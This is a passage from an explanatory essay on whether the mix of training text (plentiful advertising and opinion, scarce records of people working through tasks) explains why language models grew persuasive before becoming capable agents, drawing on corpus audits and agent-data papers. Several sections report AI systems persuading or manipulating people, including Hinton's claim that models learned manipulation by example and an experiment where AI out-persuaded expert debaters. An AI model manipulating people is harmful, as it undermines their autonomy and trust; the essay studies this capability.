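# Persuasive text and action records in language model training data

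## What is the argument from training data, and what must be true for it to hold?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Developers train one on an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting it until its predictions improve. What the model can do afterwards depends partly on what people publish. The web is full of advertisements, reviews, opinion columns and debates. Records of somebody working through a long task, with the searches, dead ends and corrections left in, appear to be much rarer. According to the argument from training data, this difference explains why language models became good at changing people's minds before they could reliably carry out long tasks.

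### How a model learns from text

Developers split training text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the total of −log p(next token | all previous tokens) over the whole collection, and this total is small when the model gives high probability to what the writers wrote. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, a reader changed her mind, or a task succeeded. These things affect training only to the extent that they help predict the text.

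Most of this happens in pretraining, when the model first learns from a large, mostly web-crawled body of text called the pretraining corpus. Many developers now follow this with mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on selected data. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define mid-training as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, which adds specialised material such as code or mathematics while keeping some general text in the mixture. Post-training comes last. It turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent, a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Developers do this with worked examples, human ratings, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

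*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of general text, then 1 trillion from the same corpus after stricter quality filtering, then 0.9 trillion that extended its context length and introduced reasoning and agent data. Records of agents at work therefore first appeared in about the last 8 percent of the training tokens, and made up only part of them. In the mid-training schedule of *ZGCM-1* (2026), agent data rises from 1.5 to 3.3 percent of the mixture over about 600 billion tokens.

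### One op-ed, three documents

In an invented example, a columnist writes an op-ed arguing that her city should make its buses free. The published column is a finished artifact, meaning a final text without the drafts, searches and mistakes that led to it. A guide to writing op-eds is how-to text, meaning instructions for doing a task. An action trace would record, in order, each step the columnist took and what she observed after it. In this trace, she searches for results from other cities and finds a news story reporting a 40 percent rise in ridership. She opens the transport agency's report, finds that the rise was 23 percent and that the higher figure came from a single route, and corrects her draft. The word counter shows 1,100 words and the limit is 750, so she cuts the paragraph on parking. Her editor replies that the ending repeats the opening, so she rewrites the ending and files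 the column.

| Document | A passage from it | What the model has to go on | What training strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published column | "Ridership rose 23 percent. Our council should follow." | The polished sentences before it | Continuing a case fluently, with a figure where a figure belongs |
| Guide | "Check every figure against its original source." | A heading and earlier advice | Stating good advice about figures |
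| Log | Changes 40 to 23 in the draft | The agency's report, just opened | Choosing the next step in the light of a result, and repairing an error |

The number 23 appears in both the column and the log, but a model learns different things from each. In the log, the agency's report comes just before the number, so the best way to predict the number is to copy it from the report. In the column, no earlier text indicates the number, so training can at most teach the model to remember this particular fact or to put a plausible percentage in a place like this one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, by Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, discusses the general problem. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a predictive model fails to imitate the people or programs that produced its data if they relied on observations missing from the data. The model then treats its own outputs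 as evidence of observations that nobody made, so after producing "23 percent" it continues as though somebody had opened the report.

Finished text can still be some guide to how it was written. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats web writing as a compressed form of the thinking behind it, and writes the joint probability of a hidden thought Z and a visible text X as p(Z)p(X | Z). A model that could infer Z would predict X better, so next-token prediction puts some indirect pressure on it to reconstruct how people arrived at what they wrote. For the op-ed, however, the model would have to infer a search, a false lead and a cut paragraph from a column that shows no trace of them.

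Research on agents usually calls an action trace a trajectory. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) defines one as a sequence (o₀, m₀, t₀), (o₁, m₁, t₁), … in which o is what the agent observes, m is its reasoning and t is the tool action it takes. Real recordings often lack the reasoning. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), researchers recorded people's clicks, drags, scrolls and keystrokes with screenshots, then had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a plausible thought for each action. *CoT-Factory* (2026) notes the same gap in human web demonstrations, phone recordings and code histories, and warns that a reconstructed thought can make the recorded action likely but still contradict what the person saw a few steps earlier. A keystroke log of the columnist at work would likewise omit why she distrusted the 40 percent.

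How-to text lacks the observations found in a trace, such as an agency report that turned out to disagree with a newspaper, or an editor's reply. The two are easy to confuse because both go step by step, but converting one into the other takes a lot of work. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) sampled about 250,000 text segments, used a classifier to find those with multi-step procedures, and then had to define tools and generate the exchanges that would turn a procedure into a trajectory.

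Persuasion has an advantage over tasks like booking a flight that has little to do with the number of advertisements in the training data. An op-ed persuades through its published words, so the text is the performance that a model would need to reproduce, whereas no text about flights books one. An argument on a public forum also includes the opponent's replies, which makes it close to an action trace of persuasion that any web crawler can collect.

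### Who has argued it

Several writers have argued that the data needed to train agents is scarce. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, an essay of 30 May for their company Mechanize, wrote that free internet data had been enough for natural language processing but not for producing "reliable, competent agents". They compared the situation to training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little however much computing power was used. They expected progress to start with data on professionals doing the job and continue through reinforcement learning. They called the narrowness of agents "essentially a data problem", by which they meant that the practice environments for reinforcement learning were too few and too crude. Mechanize was setting out to supply those environments, so it also had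 a commercial interest in the diagnosis.

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up the passage in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). Two Anthropic researchers expected that by the end of 2026 an agent could do a person's taxes from start to finish. One of Patel's three reasons for doubting this was that "We don’t have a large pretraining corpus of multimodal computer use data", where "multimodal" means images of the screen as well as text. He allowed that text alone might already give models a good sense of how software interfaces work, or that reinforcement learning might need less data than he supposed. His main complaint was that models do not go on learning from experience as an employee does, and he thought that more data without a remedy for this would leave office work roughly where it was. The essay therefore supports the claim that traces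 are scarce, but only weakly supports the claim that scarcity is the main obstacle.

Researchers who build agents tend to make this argument less cautiously. *daVinci-Agency* calls the scarcity of training data with long chains of dependence the core bottleneck for long tasks. *REDSearcher* (2026) says that pretraining supplies knowledge and reasoning but no experience of acting on an environment and adjusting to the response. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a software repository as the "terminal state" of a process whose planning and debugging are no longer visible, and they attribute models' weakness at complex software engineering to that loss. All three papers propose a way to manufacture the missing data, so the researchers have some reason to overstate the problem.

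The persuasion half of the argument has its own advocates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in an interview covered by TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* that models learned to manipulate just by predicting the next word of web documents, because "people do a lot of manipulation, and AI has learned by example". In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) list persuasive language in training data first among more than ten mechanisms that might make models persuasive. The others include breadth of knowledge, reinforcement learning, plentiful feedback and tailoring to the individual, and they do not try to estimate how much each contributes.

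None of these writers joins the two halves of the argument. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* comes close. It observes that language models are getting good at talking but that reliable action on a computer is "a different beast", and it lists data first among the problems to solve. However, it discusses talking in general rather than persuasion, and by data it means practice environments and tasks. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that strong persuasion tools might well precede artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities. He reasoned that persuasion does not require general intelligence, that language modelling was advancing faster than the rest of AI, and that a system talking to millions of people gets fast feedback (Beth Barnes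 has also argued from feedback). His argument does not rely on the composition of the training corpus.

### Four premises

The joined argument therefore has to be put together from parts. It needs four premises:

1. Persuasive text is abundant in the pretraining corpus.
2. Action traces are scarce there.
3. The mix of text that a model reads shapes what it can do, and the effect survives post-training.
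4. Models are in fact stronger at persuasion than at long tasks.

Abundance seems the easiest premise to check because it requires only a count, but the count depends on how persuasive text is defined. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) notes that the boundary is hard to draw and adopts a broad definition based on style, covering text that uses rhetorical techniques to influence a reader. Jones and Bergen start from the still broader idea that influencing beliefs is one of the primary functions of language. If the category is that broad, nearly all text qualifies and the premise becomes uninformative. A useful test defines the category in advance, either narrowly (advertisements, product pages, reviews) or broadly (opinion and argument as well), and then measures the corpus after quality filters have discarded low-scoring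 pages. A tiny share under the broad definition would be strong evidence against the premise, but it might not refute it, because even one percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens.

A large natural store of traces in the pretraining corpus would be strong evidence against scarcity. Software is the obvious place to look, because programmers keep histories of their changes. For *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) collected 12.1 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program together with the discussion around them. These came to between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens, depending on how much of the surrounding code they included. But the researchers found that pull requests lack the environment's response, which is what the computer printed when the programmer ran the code, so they had to add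 build logs from elsewhere. They also report that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions.

Part of the reason lies in the training process rather than in the web. Pretraining typically processes text in stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while the trajectories in *daVinci-Agency* average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, so a model in ordinary pretraining could not see a trajectory of that length whole. A claim that action records are scarce must also specify the training stage. The NVIDIA team's mid-training data include about 39 billion tokens of agent traces, comprising more than a million trajectories, most of them generated by other models. A developer in 2026 can generate the records that the web does not supply, and a model trained on them is poor evidence about the effects of lacking such data.

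The claim that the mix of training text shapes ability is causal, so counting how much of each kind there is cannot settle it. Testing it requires two models that differ only in their training text and then go through identical post-training. If they turned out equally able, the premise would fail. Liu and colleagues ran experiments of this form on small models of up to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In their largest model, mid-training on code cut the prediction error on Python after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, while mid-training on mathematics left it at 2.175. This is good evidence that the benefit of a text is specific to its domain. It is not enough to support the argument, because code differs from general web text in topic as well as in kind, and prediction error does not directly measure the ability to finish a job. A more direct test would keep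 the topic the same and vary the register, or kind of text, for example by training one model on advertisements and op-eds about bus fares and the other on reference articles about them.

The last premise compares two abilities that have no common unit. Persuasion studies measure shifts in opinion, while agent studies often report a time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. One way around this is to compare models with skilled people at each ability, and for persuasion the result is now clear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, in written conversations about British policy. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat,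 and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The premise would fail for any date at which models also outperformed experts at long tasks by a similar margin.

The claim that persuasion came first is safest when it means that models matched ordinary persuaders while they were still unreliable at long tasks. In December 2024, Jones and Bergen still thought it unclear whether models could be significantly more persuasive than people. In mid-2025, Erdil and colleagues wrote that engineers had to supervise coding agents very closely, and Patel compared the state of computer use to that of language at the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Models did not win decisively against expert persuaders until June 2026, and agents had improved by then.

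The experiment with the debaters suggests that the abundance of persuasive text might explain little of the AI's persuasive advantage, even if all four premises are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, at about 90 seconds each, its lead over debaters who had since trained against it fell to zero. The researchers attribute the advantage to how much information an AI can deliver quickly. A model could have learned that information from encyclopedias and news reports as much as from advertisements and op-eds.

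## How much of the text that models train on is persuasive?

The claim that persuasive text is abundant depends on labels that researchers add after web pages are crawled. Several teams have now labeled very large collections. In the most detailed count, advertisements, product pages and reviews make up 15.6 percent of cleaned web text, but only about 5 percent of what two widely used quality filters keep. Filtering removes a much smaller proportion of opinion and argument, though their share of the text is harder to estimate.

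### How researchers audit a corpus

An audit needs a taxonomy, meaning a fixed list of categories with definitions. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built one that classifies web pages separately by topic (what a page is about) and format (its style, purpose and origin). The team drafted categories from existing web directories, had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, classify sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading the results. For instance, they merged comment sections and discussion forums because the model could not reliably tell them apart. The final taxonomy has 24 topics and 24 formats.

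The invented op-ed about free buses would probably fall under politics or transport by topic. Its format would be "nonfiction writing", which includes editorials. A guide to writing op-eds would count as a tutorial, and the log of the columnist at work fits none of the 24 formats.

Persuasion is defined by purpose rather than subject, so the format labels are more useful here than the topic labels. When Wettig and colleagues clustered pages by the similarity of their text, the clusters matched the topics much better than the formats. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical groupings), the overlap was 0.46 with topics and 0.13 with formats. An advertisement for a bicycle was presumably grouped with a guide to repairing one. Because automatic grouping does not recover the formats, people have to decide in advance what counts as an advertisement.

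Running a model with 405 billion parameters over an entire crawl would take far too much compute, so the team trained a classifier of 140 million parameters to reproduce its labels. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one. They then used it to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

On test pages, the smaller model gave the same format as the large model 91.8 percent of the time, and 80.5 percent for the format it handled worst. The test covered only the 79 percent of pages on which the large model was at least 75 percent confident, so accuracy on the rest is probably lower. The large model was also inconsistent, changing its format label on about 3 percent of even the confident pages when the team shuffled the order of the options and examples in its instructions.

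These figures compare one model with another. The best evidence on how models compare with people comes from *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), which applied a similar method to 23.6 billion pages. Six people labelled 1,150 documents for subject, document type, depth of reasoning and education level. The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), where P_o is how often two labellers agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

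Agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Each person agreed more closely with two strong language models, at 0.48 to 0.74, than with the other people, and the two models agreed with each other at 0.81. Hojel and colleagues use this to justify taking models as the reference. This is reasonable because a model that agrees with everyone better than they agree among themselves may be close to a consensus reading. But models trained on similar text can also share mistakes, which would make them agree more without being right. The scores average over four kinds of label, only one of which is document type, but they still suggest that no audit can determine the share of advertisements to a tenth of a percentage point, since people would disagree about which documents count as advertisements.

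Labelling errors can distort small shares proportionally more than large ones. Let p be the true share of a format, r the fraction of its pages that the classifier finds, and f the fraction of all other pages that it wrongly adds. The measured share is then rp + f(1 − p). Suppose r is 0.9 and f is 0.02. A format with a true share of 15.6 percent would be measured at 15.7 percent, because the missed pages and the wrongly added pages nearly cancel out. A format with a true share of 3.6 percent would be measured at 5.2 percent, which is too high by almost half. Totals for large groups of formats are therefore more reliable than the figure for any single small format.

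### Counting 24 formats

The corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages and the usual starting point for open training data. They began with 1.64 trillion tokens and removed garbled and duplicate pages, leaving 200 billion. Product pages account for 11.5 percent of those tokens, spam and advertisements for 2.2 percent, and user reviews for 1.9 percent. If only these three categories are counted as persuasive, persuasive text makes up 15.6 percent of the corpus, or about 31 billion tokens.

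The 15.6 percent is best read as the share of three formats that mainly sell or recommend things. The share of commercial persuasion could be higher or lower, because these formats include some text that isn't commercial persuasion and leave out some that is. "Product page" includes descriptions of university courses, and the spam category includes pages with no apparent purpose. A shop's product catalogue, however, counts as a content listing, a format with 7.9 percent of tokens that also covers site maps and search results. An article on the ten best vacuum cleaners counts as a listicle (3.1 percent), even if its publisher earns a commission on each sale.

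The broad count adds opinion and argument. Nonfiction writing adds 6.6 percent, comment sections 8.3 percent and personal blogs 22.9 percent. Organisations' news and announcements, including press releases, add 3.4 percent, and their "about us" pages add 1.7 percent. These bring the total to 58.5 percent.

For practical purposes this is an upper bound, because much of the text counted isn't persuasive. Personal blogs make up almost two-fifths of the total, and the format covers personal experiences as well as opinions, so it includes both diaries of walking holidays and appeals to vote for a candidate. Nonfiction writing includes obituaries and memoirs, and comment sections include people helping each other fix a boiler. The total drops to 35.6 percent without the blogs, and to 27.3 percent without the comment sections as well. The broad share depends mostly on how many blog posts argue for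 something, which can't be determined from a format label.

Tutorials, the format closest to how-to text, make up 3.6 percent of tokens. They include recipes, do-it-yourself instructions and online courses. Guides to a company's own products are counted under customer support, which makes up another 0.8 percent. Before quality filtering, there is more than four times as much sales text as instructional text.

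All of these shares are of the text left after cleaning, which removes most crawled pages. Hojel and colleagues started with 248.4 billion pages and kept 9.5 percent. Removing duplicates eliminated 71.6 percent of the original pages, and filters for language and basic quality eliminated most of the rest. Commercial pages often repeat the same text across many addresses, so they may well make up a larger share of an uncleaned crawl.

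### The same question asked by linguists

Linguists have a longer tradition of sorting text by register, and their categories come closer to the distinction needed here. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on CORE, a collection of web pages labeled by register. It assigns a page to any of nine main registers for which the page scores above 0.4, so a page can have one label, several or none. They applied it to the English part of HPLT 2.0, a collection that a European research consortium assembled from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

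One of the nine registers, "informational persuasion", covers advertisements and commercial sites and contains about 421 billion tokens. Opinion, which covers reviews, opinion blogs and religious sermons, contains 416 billion, and how-to instructions contain 100 billion. The nine registers total about 2,849 billion tokens, so informational persuasion and opinion would each make up roughly 15 percent and how-to instructions 3.5 percent.

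These percentages are rough because the categories do not divide the text cleanly. The subregister for descriptions of a thing or person has 781 billion tokens, but its parent, informational description, has only 695 billion, so the two counts must follow different rules. Perhaps pages with two main registers count towards the subregister but not the parent. Because of this mismatch, the sum of 2,849 billion tokens is not a true total, and the shares could be off by several points.

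Even so, these figures are close to those of Wettig and colleagues, who found 15.6 percent for selling and reviewing and 3.6 percent for tutorials. The match is partly luck, since one scheme includes reviews in the narrow count and the other classes them as opinion. But the two teams used different definitions and sources of labels, and both found that commercial text makes up roughly a seventh of the English web after basic cleaning.

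The opinion register is a more direct measure of persuasive text than formats are, because a page has to read as opinionated to qualify. We know from formats only that blogs, comments, nonfiction and organisations' own pages hold another 43 percent of tokens, some unknown part of which argues for something. Adding the opinion register to informational persuasion gives about 30 percent, a more believable figure for persuasive text in the broad sense than 58.5 percent. It would still leave out a news feature that argues by its choice of facts.

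In other languages, the commercial share of pages can be even higher. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, with register labels for 104 of them. Informational persuasion accounts for 31 percent of documents in German, 32 percent in French and Dutch, 33 percent in Danish, 36 percent in Polish and Slovak, and 37 percent in Czech. Much of it carries the more specific label "description with intent to sell". In English, the most prominent label is instead the description of a thing or person, at 33 percent of a random sample. Narrative text such as news makes up 84 percent of documents in Nepali and 77 percent in Somali, so the amount of advertising on the web is partly due to rich consumer markets.

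The European figures are shares of documents, whereas those from the other two teams are shares of tokens, the units models train on. If commercial pages averaged 400 tokens and all other pages averaged 1,000, a 35 percent share of documents would be only an 18 percent share of tokens. These lengths are invented, but product pages tend to be short, so the gap between 15 percent and 35 percent may be due as much to the difference in units as to the difference in language.

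Earlier processing can also change which kinds of text are most common. In HPLT 2.0 the most frequent subregisters were blogs and encyclopedia articles, while in HPLT 3.0 they are news reports and descriptions with intent to sell. Oepen and colleagues think this is probably because they removed near-duplicates across the whole collection for most languages, rather than within each crawl. Popular encyclopedia pages appear in many crawls, so removing the repeats leaves a larger share for everything else.

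People also read samples of HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages, an average of about 348 documents in each. They were looking for defects such as pornography, leftover menus and unnatural text, so their work doesn't provide an independent check on the register shares. People also apply such categories loosely. Of two people who read Czech samples, one marked 34 percent of the texts as unnatural and the other marked 1 percent. The most frequent phrases in the collection are a cruder sign of commercial content. "Slot online" occurs 33 million times in the Indonesian text, and "online casino" occurs 13 million times in the Dutch text.

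### What quality filters remove

Most developers now go beyond basic cleaning of web text by scoring every page with a quality filter and keeping the best. Wettig and colleagues applied two well-known filters to their 200 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a model of 110 million parameters trained to reproduce a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext is a simpler program that uses words and pairs of words to score pages, with high scores going to those that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. With each filter, they kept the top-scoring 30 billion tokens, or 15 percent of the corpus, and counted the formats again.

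| Share of tokens (percent) | Before filtering | After DCLM-fasttext | After FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Narrow count | 15.6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Organisations' news | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 26.0 | 16.2 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 11.0 | 13.7 |
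| Comment sections | 8.3 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Broad count | 58.5 | 55.7 | 43.1 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.7 |

Both filters cut the narrow count by about two-thirds and raise the share of nonfiction writing, the format that contains editorials and essays. The filters keep 15 percent of all text, so the fraction of a format that survives is 0.15 times its share after filtering, divided by its share before. DCLM-fasttext keeps 3.7 percent of the text on product pages and 25 percent of nonfiction writing, and FineWeb-Edu keeps 5.3 percent and 31 percent. A passage of nonfiction writing is therefore about six or seven times as likely to pass the filter as a passage from a product page.

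Neither filter has a rule against persuasion, but product pages score badly because a list of dimensions and delivery times teaches little and looks nothing like an answer from GPT-4. A good editorial scores well on both filters because it explains its subject in complete paragraphs. The persuasive text in a filtered corpus is therefore mostly argument, with much less sales copy.

Advertisements and reviews, which make up the narrow count of persuasive text, far outnumber tutorials in the cleaned web, but not after further filtering. After DCLM-fasttext, the narrow count is 5.4 percent and tutorials are 5.1 percent. After FineWeb-Edu, the narrow count is 4.8 percent and tutorials are 6.7 percent. The claim that persuasive text is abundant in the training data of recent models therefore depends on the broad definition, under which most persuasive text is opinion writing.

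Two developers who start from the same crawl could end up with broad counts of persuasive text almost 13 percentage points apart, depending on which filter they use. DCLM-fasttext raises the share of blogs and comment sections, and raises pages about politics from 7.9 to 12.4 percent. FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of blogs and comments and barely changes that of politics (8.5 percent). It fills much of the space with encyclopedia-style articles, which rise from 3.6 to 15.2 percent, and academic writing, which rises from 2.7 to 9.7 percent.

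Developers can also set the proportions of different kinds of text directly. According to Wettig and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 mentioned using classifiers to reduce the share of over-represented kinds. Wettig and colleagues also trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats to find the mixture best suited to two standard question-answering benchmarks. The recommended mixture had 5.3 percent product pages, 20.3 percent tutorials, and practically no spam or user reviews. Tuning a corpus for exam-style questions therefore shifts its mix of formats in the same direction as filtering does.

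Even 5 percent of a very large corpus is a great deal of text, and some pages in formats other than advertising also try to sell something. A mortgage lender's article may explain clearly how interest rates work and then recommend the lender's own loan, and a scheme that gives each page one format would not label it advertising. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by rating each document on 18 separate properties. One of them, commercial bias, rates how far commercial interests affect a document's objectivity on a five-level scale.

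Idahl and colleagues used these ratings to check Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus from NVIDIA whose creators had sorted it into five quality tiers with a set of classifiers. They took 10,000 documents from each tier. The higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the "high" tier still contained documents with heavy commercial bias and some that were pure marketing. This is evidence that filtering by a single quality score does not remove all commercial persuasion, and that the narrow count after filtering is probably too low. The ratings need some caution because the team tested their labelling models against Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, rather than against people, and they acknowledge that their models and Gemini may share biases.

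### How much of it is political?

Political argument is worth counting separately because the strongest recent experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, including the contest between AI systems and elite debaters on British policy. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text. They then used two mid-sized language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of the two breaking ties.

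On average, 5.4 percent of documents in the pretraining and mid-training sets had a political leaning. The Pile, the oldest corpus and the one used to train Pythia, had the highest share, at 6.2 percent. OLMo 3's main pretraining corpus had 6.0 percent, its more heavily filtered mid-training corpus had 4.9 percent, and the web corpus used to train Falcon 2 had 4.5 percent. Each corpus had between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

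A political leaning is an imperfect sign that a text is trying to persuade. The bus column would count as left-leaning, and so might a report that sympathizes with a strike without making an argument. A centrist op-ed counts as neutral, along with recipes and football results. Ceron and colleagues group centrist and apolitical text together because even experts cannot consistently tell apolitical text from political text that has no leaning. They also found that most of the neutral documents were on nonpolitical topics, which limits how much centrist argument the count could have missed.

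The classifier's errors could make the figure too low or too high. On a test set of American news articles, it identified 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, so a count based on it may be too low. It also labeled 14 percent of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. About 95 percent of the documents in the corpora are neutral, so the same error rate there would produce a political share of 13 percent from false labels alone. The measured share is far lower, so the classifier must be much more accurate on ordinary web pages than on news. But a false-label rate of just 2 percent would still account for about a third of the measured share. The classifier did better on a sample of only 145 documents from the OLMo 3 corpus, identifying 81 percent of the left-leaning and 89 percent of the right-leaning examples.

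People also disagree about stance labels. When two annotators judged the stance of 200 documents on eight policy issues, their agreement (κ) averaged 0.655. It was 0.887 on environmental protection and 0.483 on restrictive financial policy.

Political text makes up a smaller share of post-training data than of pretraining data. For OLMo 3, 2.6 percent of the documents used as worked examples had a political leaning, as did 2.3 percent of those used to teach the model which of two answers people prefer. Ceron and colleagues did not analyse the final stage, reinforcement learning, because its data consist mainly of mathematics and code. The set of worked examples is also much smaller, at 3 gigabytes compared with about 4,000 for the main pretraining corpus, so nearly all the political text that OLMo 3 trains on comes before post-training.

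The share of 5 or 6 percent is compatible with the 30 percent suggested by the register counts, because most persuasion on the web is about products, films, religion or football rather than politics.

### Code, papers and synthetic text

Every share given so far describes web text or, in the political audit, a corpus without its code and mathematics. Models also train on code, scientific papers, books and text that other models have written. Each of these lowers the persuasive share of the full mixture. A format's share of the full mixture is its share of the web text multiplied by the web's share of the mixture, plus whatever the other sources contribute.

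Hojel and colleagues trained one of their test models on equal parts of Python code and DCLM-baseline, a public web corpus that keeps the top tenth of pages as ranked by the DCLM-fasttext filter. If selling and reviewing make up about 5.4 percent of such web text, as in the count by Wettig and colleagues, they make up about 2.7 percent of that model's training data. Half is an unusually large share of code for a general model, but the same reasoning applies to any mixture.

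The collections that Idahl and colleagues rated include text from outside the ordinary web, with 365 million documents extracted from PDF files and 78 million synthetic documents written as instructions and conversations. Papers and reports in PDF form can argue a case. Synthetic text is harder to classify because its format depends on the developer's instructions to the model that wrote it. Some developers have models rewrite existing web pages. Hojel and colleagues tested one such corpus, in which a Llama model had rewritten mathematical pages. If a developer had product pages rewritten as neutral explanations, an audit of the original crawl would no longer describe the text the new model is trained on.

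Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the most capable models, because the leading laboratories do not publish the composition of their training data. Hojel and colleagues noted in 2025 that even developers who release a model's parameters "rarely disclose the composition of their datasets", and that the field was becoming less transparent as datasets grew. The open corpora are a reasonable guide to the raw material, since leading models also rely heavily on crawled web text, but the two public filters differ so widely that the corpora are a poor guide to how much of each kind of text a laboratory keeps.

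Wettig and colleagues mention that researchers have estimated the mixture of a private corpus indirectly, from its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. This is possible because the splitting rules reflect which strings of letters were common in the data. The method is suited to telling languages apart, or code from prose, but it would probably not help much with advertisements and editorials, which use largely the same English words.

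## How rare are records of people doing long tasks?

The audits that count advertisements and tutorials have no category for action traces, so there is no published figure for their share of the web. The amounts researchers have collected allow only a rough estimate. Programmers leave hundreds of billions of tokens of partial records, which preserve their edits but very little of what they saw while working. Fuller recordings of people at work are much scarcer. In *ScribeAgent*, Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) described 6 billion tokens of recorded work on websites as unmatched in earlier research on web agents. That is one token for every 4,000 in a large web corpus.

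### The missing category

Wettig and colleagues sort web pages into 24 formats, none of which fits action traces well. A trace might be labelled "documentation", which includes source code, or "structured data", which includes tables and data files. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses two lists of document types, one of which copies these 24 formats. The other has labels for pornography and garbled machine-generated text, but none for records of work.

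The lack of a category for traces is weak evidence that they are rare. Wettig and colleagues wanted each category to have a reasonable presence in the corpus, yet they gave customer support its own label at 0.8 percent of tokens. If traces had made up several percent of the pages they looked at, they would probably have noticed. But they started from existing web directories and a list of common sites, and a kind of text that nobody was looking for could easily go unnoticed at a tenth of a percent, which is 24 billion tokens in a corpus of 24 trillion.

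Researchers could add the category and run the count again, but labelling errors distort the smallest shares most. If traces made up 0.01 percent of a corpus and the classifier wrongly labelled 0.1 percent of everything else as traces, the measured share would be about eleven times the true one. Someone would have to read a large sample of the flagged pages to correct the figure.

### What instructions leave out

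How-to text is much easier to find than records of people doing long tasks. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* found explicit multi-step procedures in about 14 percent of the text segments it sampled. This is about four times the share of tutorials in the cleaned web, partly because a procedure can appear in a product manual or a news report, and partly because the sample came from a corpus already filtered for quality. The paper acknowledges that such texts "do not contain explicit agentic trajectories".

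The work needed to turn these procedures into trajectories indicates what they lack. One of the paper's examples is claiming back hospital costs, for which a guide might tell the patient to fill in a form, attach the receipts and submit the claim. A language model's first trajectories from such texts were complete but too straightforward, so the model rewrote them with vaguer requests, more realistic replies and longer chains of dependent steps. A second model then removed trajectories containing details that nobody had supplied, such as a claim number.

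The first versions were probably too simple because a guide usually describes the case in which everything works. A model can learn from it that receipts come before submission, but not what to do when the website rejects a receipt that looks good. Troubleshooting pages are a partial exception, since they pair an error with a remedy, but they rarely include the remedies that somebody tried first without success. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built for office and software work, likewise lists failed attempts among the things that execution trajectories add.

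### One repair and the records it leaves

Software is the best place to look for natural traces, and an invented example of a bug fix makes it easier to see what each kind of record preserves. A programmer maintains a bus timetable app, and a user reports that night buses appear an hour late when the clocks change. The programmer searches the code, opens the wrong file, then finds the right one and changes a line. Two tests fail. She reads the error messages, undoes her change and writes a different fix, and the tests pass. A colleague reviews the fix and asks her to add a comment explaining it. She does, and he accepts the change.

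A commit history is the series of changes that programmers save to a project. It would contain the second fix and a short message, but probably neither the first fix nor the failed tests. Singhal and colleagues built 16 billion tokens of training text from such histories. Some of their documents give the files before a change and ask the model to produce the changed files. Others give a file's first version, then up to several dozen commits in order, then the final version. This teaches a model to keep track of a changing file, but not why anybody changed it, and the commit messages often don't explain much. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which built training data for coding agents, found messages as terse as "fix" and "update" and used a language model to write fuller ones.

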